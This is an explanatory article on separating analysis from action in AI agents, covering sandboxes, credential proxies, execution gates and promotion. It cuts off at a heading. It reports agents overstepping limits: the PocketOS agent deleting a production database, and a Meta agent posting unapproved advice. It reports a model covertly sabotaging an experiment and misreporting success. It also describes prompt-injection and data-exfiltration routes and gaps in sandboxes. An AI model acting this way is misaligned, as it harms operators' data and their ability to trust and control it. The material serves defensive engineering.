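# Separating analysis from action in AI agents: sandboxes, execution gates and review before release

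## What an AI agent does and why its actions are limited

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result, until the model has an answer. Companies use agents to write software, search documents and maintain computer systems. An agent that can read a company's files to find a fault can often also delete those files or send them to a stranger. Engineers have developed several designs that let an agent read files but restrict its other actions.

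An engineer might ask an agent to find out why the customer database is slow. The program around the model puts the request into a prompt, along with a list of tools, such as one that runs database queries and another that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The model then produces text, which is either a reply to the engineer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For example, the model might call the query tool with a query that lists the ten slowest operations of the past hour. The tool call alone does nothing to the database. The program reads it, runs the query over its own connection with its own password, and appends the output to the prompt. The model uses the longer prompt to produce its next text, perhaps a request for the layout of the table that the slow operations share. A few rounds later, it replies that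 the table lacks an index, a lookup structure that lets the database find rows without reading every one.

Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, says the model "never runs anything on its own". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. To read a file, the model outputs a few lines of structured text with the tool's name, the command and an identifying number, and the file's contents come back under the same number. One user instruction can set off hundreds of these rounds. Engineers call the program around the model the harness, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) includes constraints and control points among the things the harness supplies.

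Ordinary software carries out the actions a model proposes, and it can refuse a request, hold it for a person to review, or run it on a copy of the database. Every design for limiting agents works at this step, between the proposed action and its effect. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output the system must validate before anything runs. Who controls this step varies. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the customer's program is usually notified of the action only after it is over. A company that wants to check those actions beforehand has to switch the tool off or supply its own version.

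### Four causes of a dangerous action

An AI agent's tool call could delete half of a customer table. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's March 2026 account of a system that screens the actions of the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might do something like this.

An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, it might delete two million old rows to make a database table faster. In a real case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server. A more serious case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the company's coding agent was working in a staging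 environment (a rehearsal copy of the live system) when it encountered a credential that did not match. It decided to delete a storage volume to fix the problem, and found the necessary access token in an unrelated part of the company's data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that this single call erased the production database and its backups and led to a 30-hour outage. Other coverage says the company later recovered the data.

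An honest mistake looks similar from outside. The agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by running a heavy load test on the live database because it thinks it is using a test copy.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a note on an Anthropic announcement of the same name, describes prompt injection as an attacker smuggling malicious instructions to an agent inside content that the agent reads from elsewhere. In the slow-database example, a customer might have used the delivery-notes field to tell any AI system to copy the table to an outside address. The model receives the engineer's request and the customer's instruction as parts of one long text, and it may follow either. Dehghantanha's example is a software project whose README file, the introductory page that programmers read first, contains an instruction for the AI to download and run a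 program. An agent that has a shell tool and is meant only to set up the project may comply.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own against the user's. For example, an agent that had argued against a database migration might falsify the test timings to make the migration look like a failure. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found similar behaviour in a simulated AI laboratory. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an experiment, so it replaced the key input file with zeros, let the run finish, and reported a routine success. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never did so in a combined 200 runs, but the comparison is weak because the researchers had refined the scenario partly on Gemini. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see misalignment of this sort in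 practice. In September it published an alignment assessment of several incidents from cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an outside evaluator, to have the incidents investigated independently.

Each cause has its own remedy, such as better training, clearer instructions or a filter on what the agent reads. A limit on actions can work without anyone identifying the cause. The command that deletes the customer table is the same whether it results from overeagerness, confusion, an attacker or the model's own aim, so software that blocks the command blocks it in every case. Anthropic makes this argument for blocking actions, but acknowledges that it tuned its own check to overeagerness and mistakes, the two causes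 for which it had real examples.

The argument has limits. An agent that has made a mistake may well accept the correction, but one following an attacker's instructions may look for another way to carry them out. An attacker can also choose an action that looks ordinary. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a malicious tool that sends out all the data it can reach. He doubts that any version of Anthropic's check could catch this. Removing the data or the network connection would work better in that case than judging the command. A check on the agent's commands also can't catch harm that doesn't pass through a tool call, such as when the engineer acts on a falsified report.

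### What makes material sensitive

Material can be sensitive because it is confidential, hazardous or untrusted, and a limit that works for one kind may do nothing for another.

Confidential material is content whose owner restricts who may see it, such as the rows of the customer table. Protecting it depends on limiting how the agent can send it out, including through messages, uploads, web requests and even the text of a search query. Hazardous material does more harm the more people know it, whoever owns it. Methods for making a pathogen spread more easily are the usual example, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious operations. The agent's answer can itself be harmful in these cases, and isolating the agent from production systems does not help if the wrong person reads that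 answer.

Web pages, emails, uploaded documents and any database field that strangers can fill in are untrusted and may carry an attack, so the agent's actions have to be limited after it reads them. A customer email can be both confidential and untrusted, which is especially risky because the attacker's instructions then arrive alongside data worth stealing.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and confinement

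Computer security researchers were dealing with borrowed and unreliable programs decades before language models existed. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for shared systems. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a permission. For example, an agent that diagnoses a slow database needs permission to read performance statistics but not to delete tables.

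Organisations rarely achieve least privilege even for conventional software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more permissions than they needed. Agents make it harder because their value lies in doing things that nobody listed in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that the principle has to apply at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which table or recipient the call names, how much of the output returns to the model, and how much authority the agent passes on to a helper agent. In the 544 scenarios of *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough. Anthropic's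 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an agent told to set up read-only access to billing data sought a role with full administrative control. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* proposes training models to treat extra privilege as a last resort. Such training may make agents choose over-privileged tools less often, but they could still do so unless those tools are withheld.

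Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Checking only most routes gives much weaker protection than checking all of them, because a single unchecked route is enough to bypass the checks. For example, Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. An organisation that adds a database tool from an outside server therefore adds a route that the sandbox does not cover.

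Neither principle limits what a program does with data it may legitimately read. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can give private data to somebody else's program, the "service", and be sure that it passes nothing to anyone but the customer. He observed that a leak, unlike a bad result, generally leaves no evidence. His list of possible leaks includes files and messages, but also less obvious channels. The service could encode data in the bill it sends, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can read the pattern. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson judged that rule quite impractical. He instead required that any program it calls be either trusted or confined too. Where blocking a hidden channel is too burdensome, the customer can accept a limit on how much information it carries.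 An agent with customer records and a web search tool is in the same position as Lampson's service, since each search query is a legitimate message that could contain a customer's name.

### Miss rate and false block rate

Any check on an agent's actions can make two kinds of error. Suppose an agent proposes 20 dangerous actions and 980 harmless ones, and a check stops 17 of the dangerous actions and 49 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, is 3 out of 20, or 15%. Its false block rate, the share of harmless actions it stops, is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even with a false block rate of 5%, 49 of the 66 actions the check stopped, or about three in four, were harmless.

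Neither the miss rate nor the false-block rate means much without the other. A check that blocks everything, for example, has a miss rate of zero. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends reporting false denials, delay and the burden on users in the same table as attacks stopped. Anthropic's published figures show the trade-off. A fast filter alone missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check of the actions the filter flagged cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

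A miss rate also depends on which actions were tested. The same two-stage system missed only 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out. The 17% figure is based on just 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that one gets through. If an agent makes five dangerous attempts against a check that misses 15% of them, and the misses are independent, at least one attempt gets through 56% of the time.

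Engineers can avoid relying on such a check alone. A sandbox with no production path is an isolated environment where the agent can run commands freely, with no network link, password or shared disk leading to live systems. Engineers can also split planning from execution, so that one component chooses the steps and another has the power to carry them out. An execution gate holds every proposed action of a given kind until a check outside the acting model has passed it. The reviewer may be a person or a second model, and the two fail in different ways. The last safeguard is release review of the finished work. For example, someone reads the report on the slow database, including its sample customer rows, before it goes to an outside contractor.

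## Where analysis ends and action begins

To let an agent analyse freely while restricting its actions, engineers need a rule for telling the two apart. Classifying operations by their external effects is more reliable than classifying them by tool name, because the same shell tool can count the lines in a file or erase a disk. An external effect is any change, disclosure or message that reaches people or systems outside the agent's own workspace. An operation with such an effect is an action, even if its purpose was only to look something up, and any other operation is analysis, however much computing it takes.

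Toolmakers already publish labels that describe what their tools do. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has four labels, which state whether a tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. The protocol's maintainers treat all four as hints, because a developer can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. An accurate read-only label means only that a tool doesn't modify its environment, so a web search tool can carry the label and still give private data away. The maintainers add that the risk of an email search tool depends on what other tools the agent has. They recommend sandboxes and network controls where guarantees are needed.

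### Four classes of effect

| Class | What happens | Example with the slow database |
|---|---|---|
| Computation alone | Nothing lasting changes, and nothing leaves the workspace | Comparing query times in a log that the workspace already holds |
| Reversible local change | Something changes inside the workspace, and someone can restore it | Adding an index to a throwaway copy of the database |
| Reversible external change | Something changes outside the workspace, and someone can put it back before it does harm | Adding the same index to the live database |
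| Irreversible external change | Something changes outside the workspace that nobody can fully undo, or information reaches an outsider | Emailing the customer table to a stranger |

The classes depend on where the workspace ends. If a workspace folder holds the only copy of a file the company needs, that folder is part of production, and deleting the file is an irreversible external change. The company also has to decide whether the model's provider is inside the boundary. Anthropic notes in its guide to isolating its coding agent Claude Code that prompts and the files the agent reads go to the provider with or without a sandbox. If the company counts the provider as outside, the agent discloses a confidential file even by reading it.

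Whether an action can be reversed depends on backups and time as well as on the command. PocketOS reportedly recovered the production database that its agent had deleted, but it could not undo the outage. Reversibility is also different from stakes, since a birthday greeting can't be unsent but that rarely matters.

Some effects occur after the agent has finished. A workable rule is to classify each operation by the most serious type of effect it can trigger before someone outside the agent makes a new decision. This rule resolves most of the hard cases below.

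### How agents' actions divide in practice

Two measurements from 2026 approximate this division. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The researchers treat the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

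The 0.8% also needs careful interpretation, because Claude judged each call on its own and couldn't tell real work from security tests. The sample counts calls rather than tasks. If an agent edits files 99 times and then emails a customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but the task as a whole has an irreversible result.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it and action tools that modify something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Downloads measure installations, not how often tools are called, and Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers that supply these tools.

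Stein's categories also depend on the kind of tool. Web search counts as perception and a sandboxed code interpreter counts as action, although the search can disclose a secret and the interpreter may change nothing outside its sandbox. The two studies are compatible because file editing, which Stein counts as action, is usually reversible. Agents have gained far more ways to change things, while nearly all of their individual calls look reversible. Neither study separates local from external changes, the distinction a sandbox enforces.

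### Six borderline cases

Suppose the agent looks up an error message and includes a customer's name in the search terms. The terms become part of the web address it requests, so the site receives the name. Websites commonly log these addresses, as OpenAI explains in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The search is an irreversible external change, because the company can't remove the name from someone else's records. A search for the syntax of an index command can't be undone either, but it reveals nothing private. Since only the search terms differ, a check has to read them. OpenAI runs such a check, called Safe Url, on searches and page visits in Deep Research. When it detects that a request would pass on something the assistant learned in the conversation, it asks the user to confirm or blocks the request.

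An answer that includes an image link can leak data without any tool call. Many chat programs let an answer include an image from an outside server, which the reader's software fetches automatically. An attacker's hidden instruction can get the model to write private data into the image's address. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, reported that ChatGPT had long had this weakness and that OpenAI had begun checking images before displaying them. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram create a similar problem when they fetch link previews. The security firm PromptArmor warns that data can leave as soon as the agent replies, before anyone clicks. Such an answer is an irreversible external change, though it would be computation alone in a program that displays only plain text.

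A build server automatically compiles and tests each new version of a program, and some also install it on live systems. An agent that writes a script into its own isolated copy of the project has made a reversible local change. But if the build server takes files from that folder without review, it will run the script with its own passwords. Writing the file then counts as the worst action those passwords allow, which is often an irreversible external change.

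Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with write access to certain configuration folders can leave behind commands that run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code. Its sandbox software blocks the riskiest of these writes. On Linux, however, it sets the list of blocked locations at launch, so the list doesn't cover project folders the session creates later.

Whether running a test suite counts as analysis or action can depend on which database the tests use. Tests often create, alter and delete records to check that a program handles them correctly. These changes are local and reversible if a configuration setting directs the tests to a throwaway copy, but they could permanently delete customer records if it directs them to the live database. The command is the same either way, so a reviewer who sees only the command can't classify it. Keeping the live database's password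 out of the workspace resolves this before the run, because the tests then can't connect to that database.

Many agents save notes to memory, and the harness adds them to later prompts. Saving a note is a reversible local change if the note stays in one user's workspace and every action that might follow from it has to pass a check. Without that check, it may belong in a much higher class. Suppose an agent reads a malicious email in a sandbox and saves a note that a supplier has changed its bank account. A week later, another session with access to a payment tool reads the note and pays the attacker. Deleting the note doesn't reverse the payment. If colleagues' agents share the memory, saving the note is already an external change.

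**Advice that a person follows.** In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without approval, according to The Information, which had seen Meta's incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that an employee acted on the advice, which was wrong, and that for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Its spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question".

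Posting to the forum was an action by the definition used here, and it was reversible only until a colleague read the post. If the agent had shown the same text only to the engineer who asked, that would have been computation alone, because a person would still have had to decide whether to use it, but the damage could have been just as bad.

### The argument that analysis alone is harmless

The Meta spokesperson's defence resembles a more general argument, that a system that only analyses cannot cause harm. It rests on four premises:

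1. Harm requires some change or disclosure outside the system.
2. A system that only analyses produces answers and nothing else.
3. An answer has no effect until a person chooses to act on it.
4. That person can recognise a harmful answer and will not act on it.

The claim that harm requires an outside change is hard to dispute if a change in what people know or believe counts. But an answer can have effects before a person acts, because software may send out the information in it, as the image link shows. Engineers can largely fix this by displaying answers as plain text, and only to people who are allowed to see the inputs, though a reader can still forward the text to someone who isn't.

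People also carry out advice without checking it. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the more users trust such a system, the less they check before doing what it recommends, as when drivers follow satellite navigation. One reply, which Meta's spokesperson also made, is that a human colleague could have posted the same wrong answer. Companies already protect themselves against bad human advice, for instance by testing a change before making it on a live system. That reply is convincing where a test would expose the error, but weaker where people ask the system because they can't judge the answer themselves.

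Persuasion is a harder problem because it can change the reviewer's judgement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system confined to a sandbox can still affect the world through its human operators. It needn't lie to do so. Gwern cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary might leave out the important drawback of a plan. The usual reply, that a program without goals has no reason to mislead anyone, is fair for route planners but less reassuring for language models. As Bengio and colleagues note, developers typically make language models goal-directed through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the outputs people prefer).

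The premise about recognising harm also assumes that the reader means well. Someone who asks for hazardous material may recognise that an answer is dangerous and still want it, so the system's operator has to withhold the answer or control who can ask.

The narrower claim that an analysis-only system can't do harm without a carrier still holds despite these objections. A carrier is a person or program that acts on the system's output or passes it on. The claim is still useful, because a company can often list the carriers and put checks on them.

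### Tools versus agents

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made an influential case for limiting powerful AI to analysis. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a research charity that expected advanced AI to be an agent pursuing goals. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to ignore it.

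Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results of the action and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can choose which second step to write, and he thought nearly all existing software allowed this choice. He expected a tool with general intelligence to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

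Karnofsky also answered two objections. Some critics said a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that it could work from the data it had and explain openly what else it needed and why. Others said people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

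Modern agents fit his description closely. A programmer can turn an agent into a tool by having the harness display each tool call instead of running it, and can reverse the change just as easily.

Gwern argues, partly on economic grounds, that people will keep letting AI systems act without human approval. If a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading system's decision time, better software can at most double the overall speed, while removing the person can increase it further. He reports that in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games by around 2007. He also thinks that users want results more than recommendations, just as a driver wants to reach the destination rather than have good directions.

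The evidence so far fits the economic argument. Stein's download figures show a strong shift towards action tools. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't simply stopped supervising it.

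Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This is a good argument against taking all choice away from a system, but a weaker one against restricting its external effects. Many of the choices Gwern lists, such as which part of an input to concentrate on, involve only computation, so an agent in a sandbox can make them freely. The restriction hinders work that needs fresh data from the outside world, and work where waiting for a person is too slow.

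Gwern also counters the Google Maps example by noting that the program's answers have large external effects even though it controls no cars. Countless drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic it is supposed to predict, and sending each driver the fastest way can make everyone slower.

### Scientist AI

Karnofsky's separation comes after the model has produced its output, so it doesn't protect the reader if the model shapes that output to influence them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build the separation into training. Their 2025 paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One component generates theories about the causes of what has been observed, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

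Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world to be dangerous. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it would output only probabilities. They also want to use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from another system's proposed action and blocks the action if the chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) treats this kind of predictor as a complement to safeguards elsewhere in a system, and gives the example of a program that proposes to install a software patch.

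Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design more formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Software would first rewrite the training data so that "this product is safe" becomes "the company stated that this product is safe". The predictor would then have to estimate separately whether the statement is true, and would be less likely to imitate the people who made it. Training would also never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The paper argues that nothing in training would then directly favour predictors that steer events.

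The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper groups all possible predictors by how far their answers depart from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C measures how much training can increase that share. As an illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor after training would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

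The theorem is proved, but its value depends on whether C and R would be small in a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that they would be. They specify what rewriting the data must achieve but don't give a finished method. They also exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the safety of any agent built around the predictor.

The exclusion of agents matters because they are easy to build. In the method the 2025 paper describes, a user repeatedly asks what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, has other software carry out each answer, and feeds the results back in. Although each answer is only computation, the loop can have effects of any class. Scientist AI therefore still needs outside limits on what people and programs do with its predictions, even though it addresses the worry about manipulative answers, which a sandbox can't.

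### What the separation can promise

Suppose the agent that diagnoses the slow database works on a copy of the logs, in a sandbox with no network link and no live passwords, and one engineer receives its answer as plain text. If those limits hold, the agent can't delete the customer table, email it to anyone, leak it through an image link or plant a script on a build server, all of which would still be possible if it were only told to "only analyse". The limits would also stop an attacker's instruction in a delivery note from getting data out through a tool, because that kind of theft requires private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside, and the sandbox has no such channel.

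Several routes to harm remain. The engineer may apply a wrong diagnosis to the live system, perhaps because it is persuasive, or forward a report that still contains customers' names. If the model runs on its provider's servers, the provider receives the prompts. The sandbox may also have a flaw. There are far fewer routes than before, and those that involve the agent's answer all depend on one person reading one text, so the company knows where to put a review. The routes stay few only while every limit holds. If a live password were left in a configuration file and the sandbox had a network link to the database, the agent could again delete the customer table.

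## Sandboxes with no path to production

The operating system, a virtual machine or the network enforces a sandbox's limits, not the model. A production path is any route by which something done in the sandbox can reach an organisation's live systems and data. It may be a network link, a password in a forgotten file, a shared disk or a server that installs new code automatically. An agent in a sandbox with no production path has none of these routes, so its work reaches production only through promotion, a separate step that a person or another program takes with permissions the agent lacks.

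Several common setups that look isolated still leave a route out. Developers often treat a container, which gives a program its own view of a machine's files and processes, as a sandbox. If the container's network connection is open, an agent inside can send out anything it can read and use any password it finds. OpenAI warns in *Agent approvals & security*, its guide to running Codex, that when Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project can steal everything inside, including the Codex login.

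A staging copy that shares credentials with production is no safer than production itself. PocketOS's agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway, which hosted the database, says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token the agent found gave access to the customer's whole account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project and environment, but its set-up process didn't make clear which kind to choose.

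With a read-only connection to live data, the agent can't delete anything, but whatever it reads enters its prompt and could leave through another tool. A heavy query can also slow the live system for other users. In its internal use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) lets the agent inspect server clusters and read their logs from outside the sandbox without approval. Those commands help find faults and change nothing, but logs can contain customer data.

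A simulated world determines what the agent sees, such as an invented company with invented staff, but does not limit what the agent's commands can reach. In the misconfigured cybersecurity tests of 2026, the simulation ran on machines with a real internet connection.

### File and network limits

Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands limits access to both files and the network, as Anthropic explains in *Beyond permission prompts*. When the agent runs a command, the operating system lets the command write only to the project folder. The same limits apply to any program that the command starts. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the operating system has to enforce these limits because the harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor what the resulting program does. An attacker can therefore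 have an approved program call a forbidden one.

The network limit removes the command's direct internet connection and leaves only a local channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests. The proxy allows requests to domains on an approved list and prompts the user about new ones.

A sandbox needs limits on both network and file access. Without a network limit, an attacker who controls the agent could make it upload the engineer's SSH keys, the files used to log in to other computers. Anthropic warns that without a file limit, a command could change settings or start-up files and so gain more access the next time it runs.

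Even with both limits in place, data can leave through an approved domain. Anthropic's published default list for its cloud sessions includes every address under the main domains of Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where an attacker could rent storage and have the agent send files to it. The local sandbox's proxy also filters requests by the domain name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination. Where this matters, Anthropic suggests using a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. When it launched the sandbox, the company wrote that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". It now says, more cautiously and more accurately, that any set-up that permits outgoing traffic can leak what the agent can read.

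Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, not the built-in file tools or outside tool servers. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a software package is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it. Administrators can set Claude Code to fail closed, which means it refuses to act when the sandbox breaks, and can turn off the option that lets it retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. To cover the other tools, a company has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary.

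OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines the named modes that set Codex's limits. In read-only mode the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode it can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there, with the network off by default. The danger-full-access mode removes the limits.

Some folders stay read-only even in workspace-write mode. One is the folder where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history and scripts that run automatically, outside the sandbox, when the engineer saves a change.

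A separate setting controls when Codex must stop and ask before it crosses the sandbox's boundary. If an engineer combines read-only mode with no approval prompts, the agent can only read, because it cannot ask for more access. With full access and no prompts, tool calls take effect without sandbox restrictions or human approval.

### Credentials the agent can use but not read

An agent often needs a service that requires a password, and giving it the password opens a production path if the same password works on live systems. Anthropic recommends keeping passwords in a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds them to permitted requests. Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run in virtual machines, use such a proxy for GitHub:

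1. The agent runs an ordinary command to upload ("push") its changes. The Git program inside the virtual machine sends them to the proxy with a limited credential.
2. The proxy verifies the limited credential and checks what the request would do.
3. If the request is permitted, the proxy replaces the limited credential with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub.

Since the real token never enters the virtual machine, the agent can't find it on disk the way the PocketOS agent found Railway's. It can still use the token through the proxy, so safety depends on which requests the proxy permits. Anthropic wrote at launch that the proxy ensured the agent pushed only to the configured branch. According to its current documentation, the proxy blocks branch deletions and requests for projects outside the session, but it doesn't limit which branches a push can update. Companies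 have to set that limit on GitHub. They need it wherever a build server deploys every change made to the main branch, because the agent could then change production by pushing to that branch.

Users can store keys for other services in the same way. Each key also opens network access to the addresses it is for, even if the session's network settings would block them. A key that allows deletion therefore gives the agent a path to production, even though the agent never sees the key.

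Codex's cloud version makes passwords available during a set-up phase but not to the agent. The set-up phase also has network access, and it installs the software the task needs. Codex then removes the passwords and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts. This prevents the agent from misusing the passwords, but also from doing legitimate work that requires them.

### A checklist of production paths

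Suppose an engineer wants the agent to find an index that speeds up the slow database and to write a migration (a script that changes the database's structure). The company gives the agent a virtual machine with the project's code and a copy of the database with invented names in place of the real ones. Before the agent starts, someone checks six possible paths to production.

| Production path | What the check finds | What the company changes |
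|---|---|---|
| Network | The virtual machine can connect to the live database server | A proxy outside it allows only an internal package store and GitHub |
| Credentials | A configuration file in the project contains the live database password | The company removes the file and changes the password, which may survive in the project's history |
| Shared storage | The agent saves its reports to a folder that a live server also reads | The agent gets its own disk, which the company wipes after the task |
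| Package registries | The agent can download any public package, and a saved login lets it publish packages that live systems install | The internal store supplies only approved packages, and the company removes the login |
| Automatic deployment | A build server installs every change to the main branch on the live system | GitHub rejects the agent's pushes to that branch |
| A person copying output | The engineer plans to paste the agent's migration into the live database | A colleague reads the migration, and the engineer tries it on a second copy first |

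Package registries, the public libraries from which programmers download shared code, are easy to overlook because nearly every project needs them. Claude Code's cloud sessions can reach the common ones by default. An attacker can publish a malicious package there, and if a project includes it, the sandbox limits the damage only until the project goes live.

The check also has to cover what the build server does on other branches. Many build servers test every branch automatically, and if those tests can use a live password, the agent can reach production by pushing a test to its own branch. The company has to repeat the check as the set-up changes. NVIDIA warns that long-running sandboxes accumulate passwords and code from earlier projects, and recommends destroying and recreating them regularly.

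An agent's errors can still reach production through a person who uses its work, and a company can't close this path because the work has no value unless someone uses it. In a March 2026 statement about outages at its online store, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It added that its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. A sandbox around the AI tool would not have prevented this outage, but testing the change on a copy of the system might have.

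### Promotion and what it can undo

Engineers have several ways to promote an agent's work, and each can undo different things.

A branch keeps the agent's code apart from the main version until someone merges the two. Until then, discarding the branch undoes all the agent's changes to the code. OpenAI recommends that engineers have Codex work on a branch and save its changes often, so that the engineers can reverse them in small steps. After a merge, engineers can restore the old code but not the records that the new code deleted while running. An overlay filesystem works similarly for any kind of file, putting the agent's changes in a separate layer that the engineer can inspect and then apply or discard.

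A dry run calculates and displays what a command would do without making the changes. The engineer may notice that a command meant to remove 200 test rows would remove 200,000 real ones, before any are deleted. However, the forecast can be wrong if the data changes before the real run.

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it brings back deleted data but loses whatever people have recorded since. PocketOS's own full backup was three months old. Before Railway recovered the database, PocketOS's founder spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in another case Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and the backups saved only part of the data.

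Snapshots also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. PocketOS's founder complained that Railway kept backups on the same volume as the data, so a single call destroyed both. Railway replied that it also keeps copies offsite, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Either way, the founder had no recent backup he could restore himself.

Staged changes wait in a list until someone approves them, and the reviewer can discard any of them first. Railway's dashboard offers this and also delays deletions by 48 hours so that users can cancel them. When the PocketOS agent sent its deletion request, the delay applied only in the dashboard. The agent used an older interface meant for programs, which deleted volumes immediately. That interface was the kind of unchecked route that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, and Railway has since added the 48-hour delay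 to it.

None of these methods can undo a disclosure, because restoring the company's own systems doesn't remove an outsider's copy. The company can limit the damage from leaked passwords by cancelling them, but it has no similar remedy for a customer's leaked home address. Confidential results therefore need a review before anyone shares them.

### The Replit deletion

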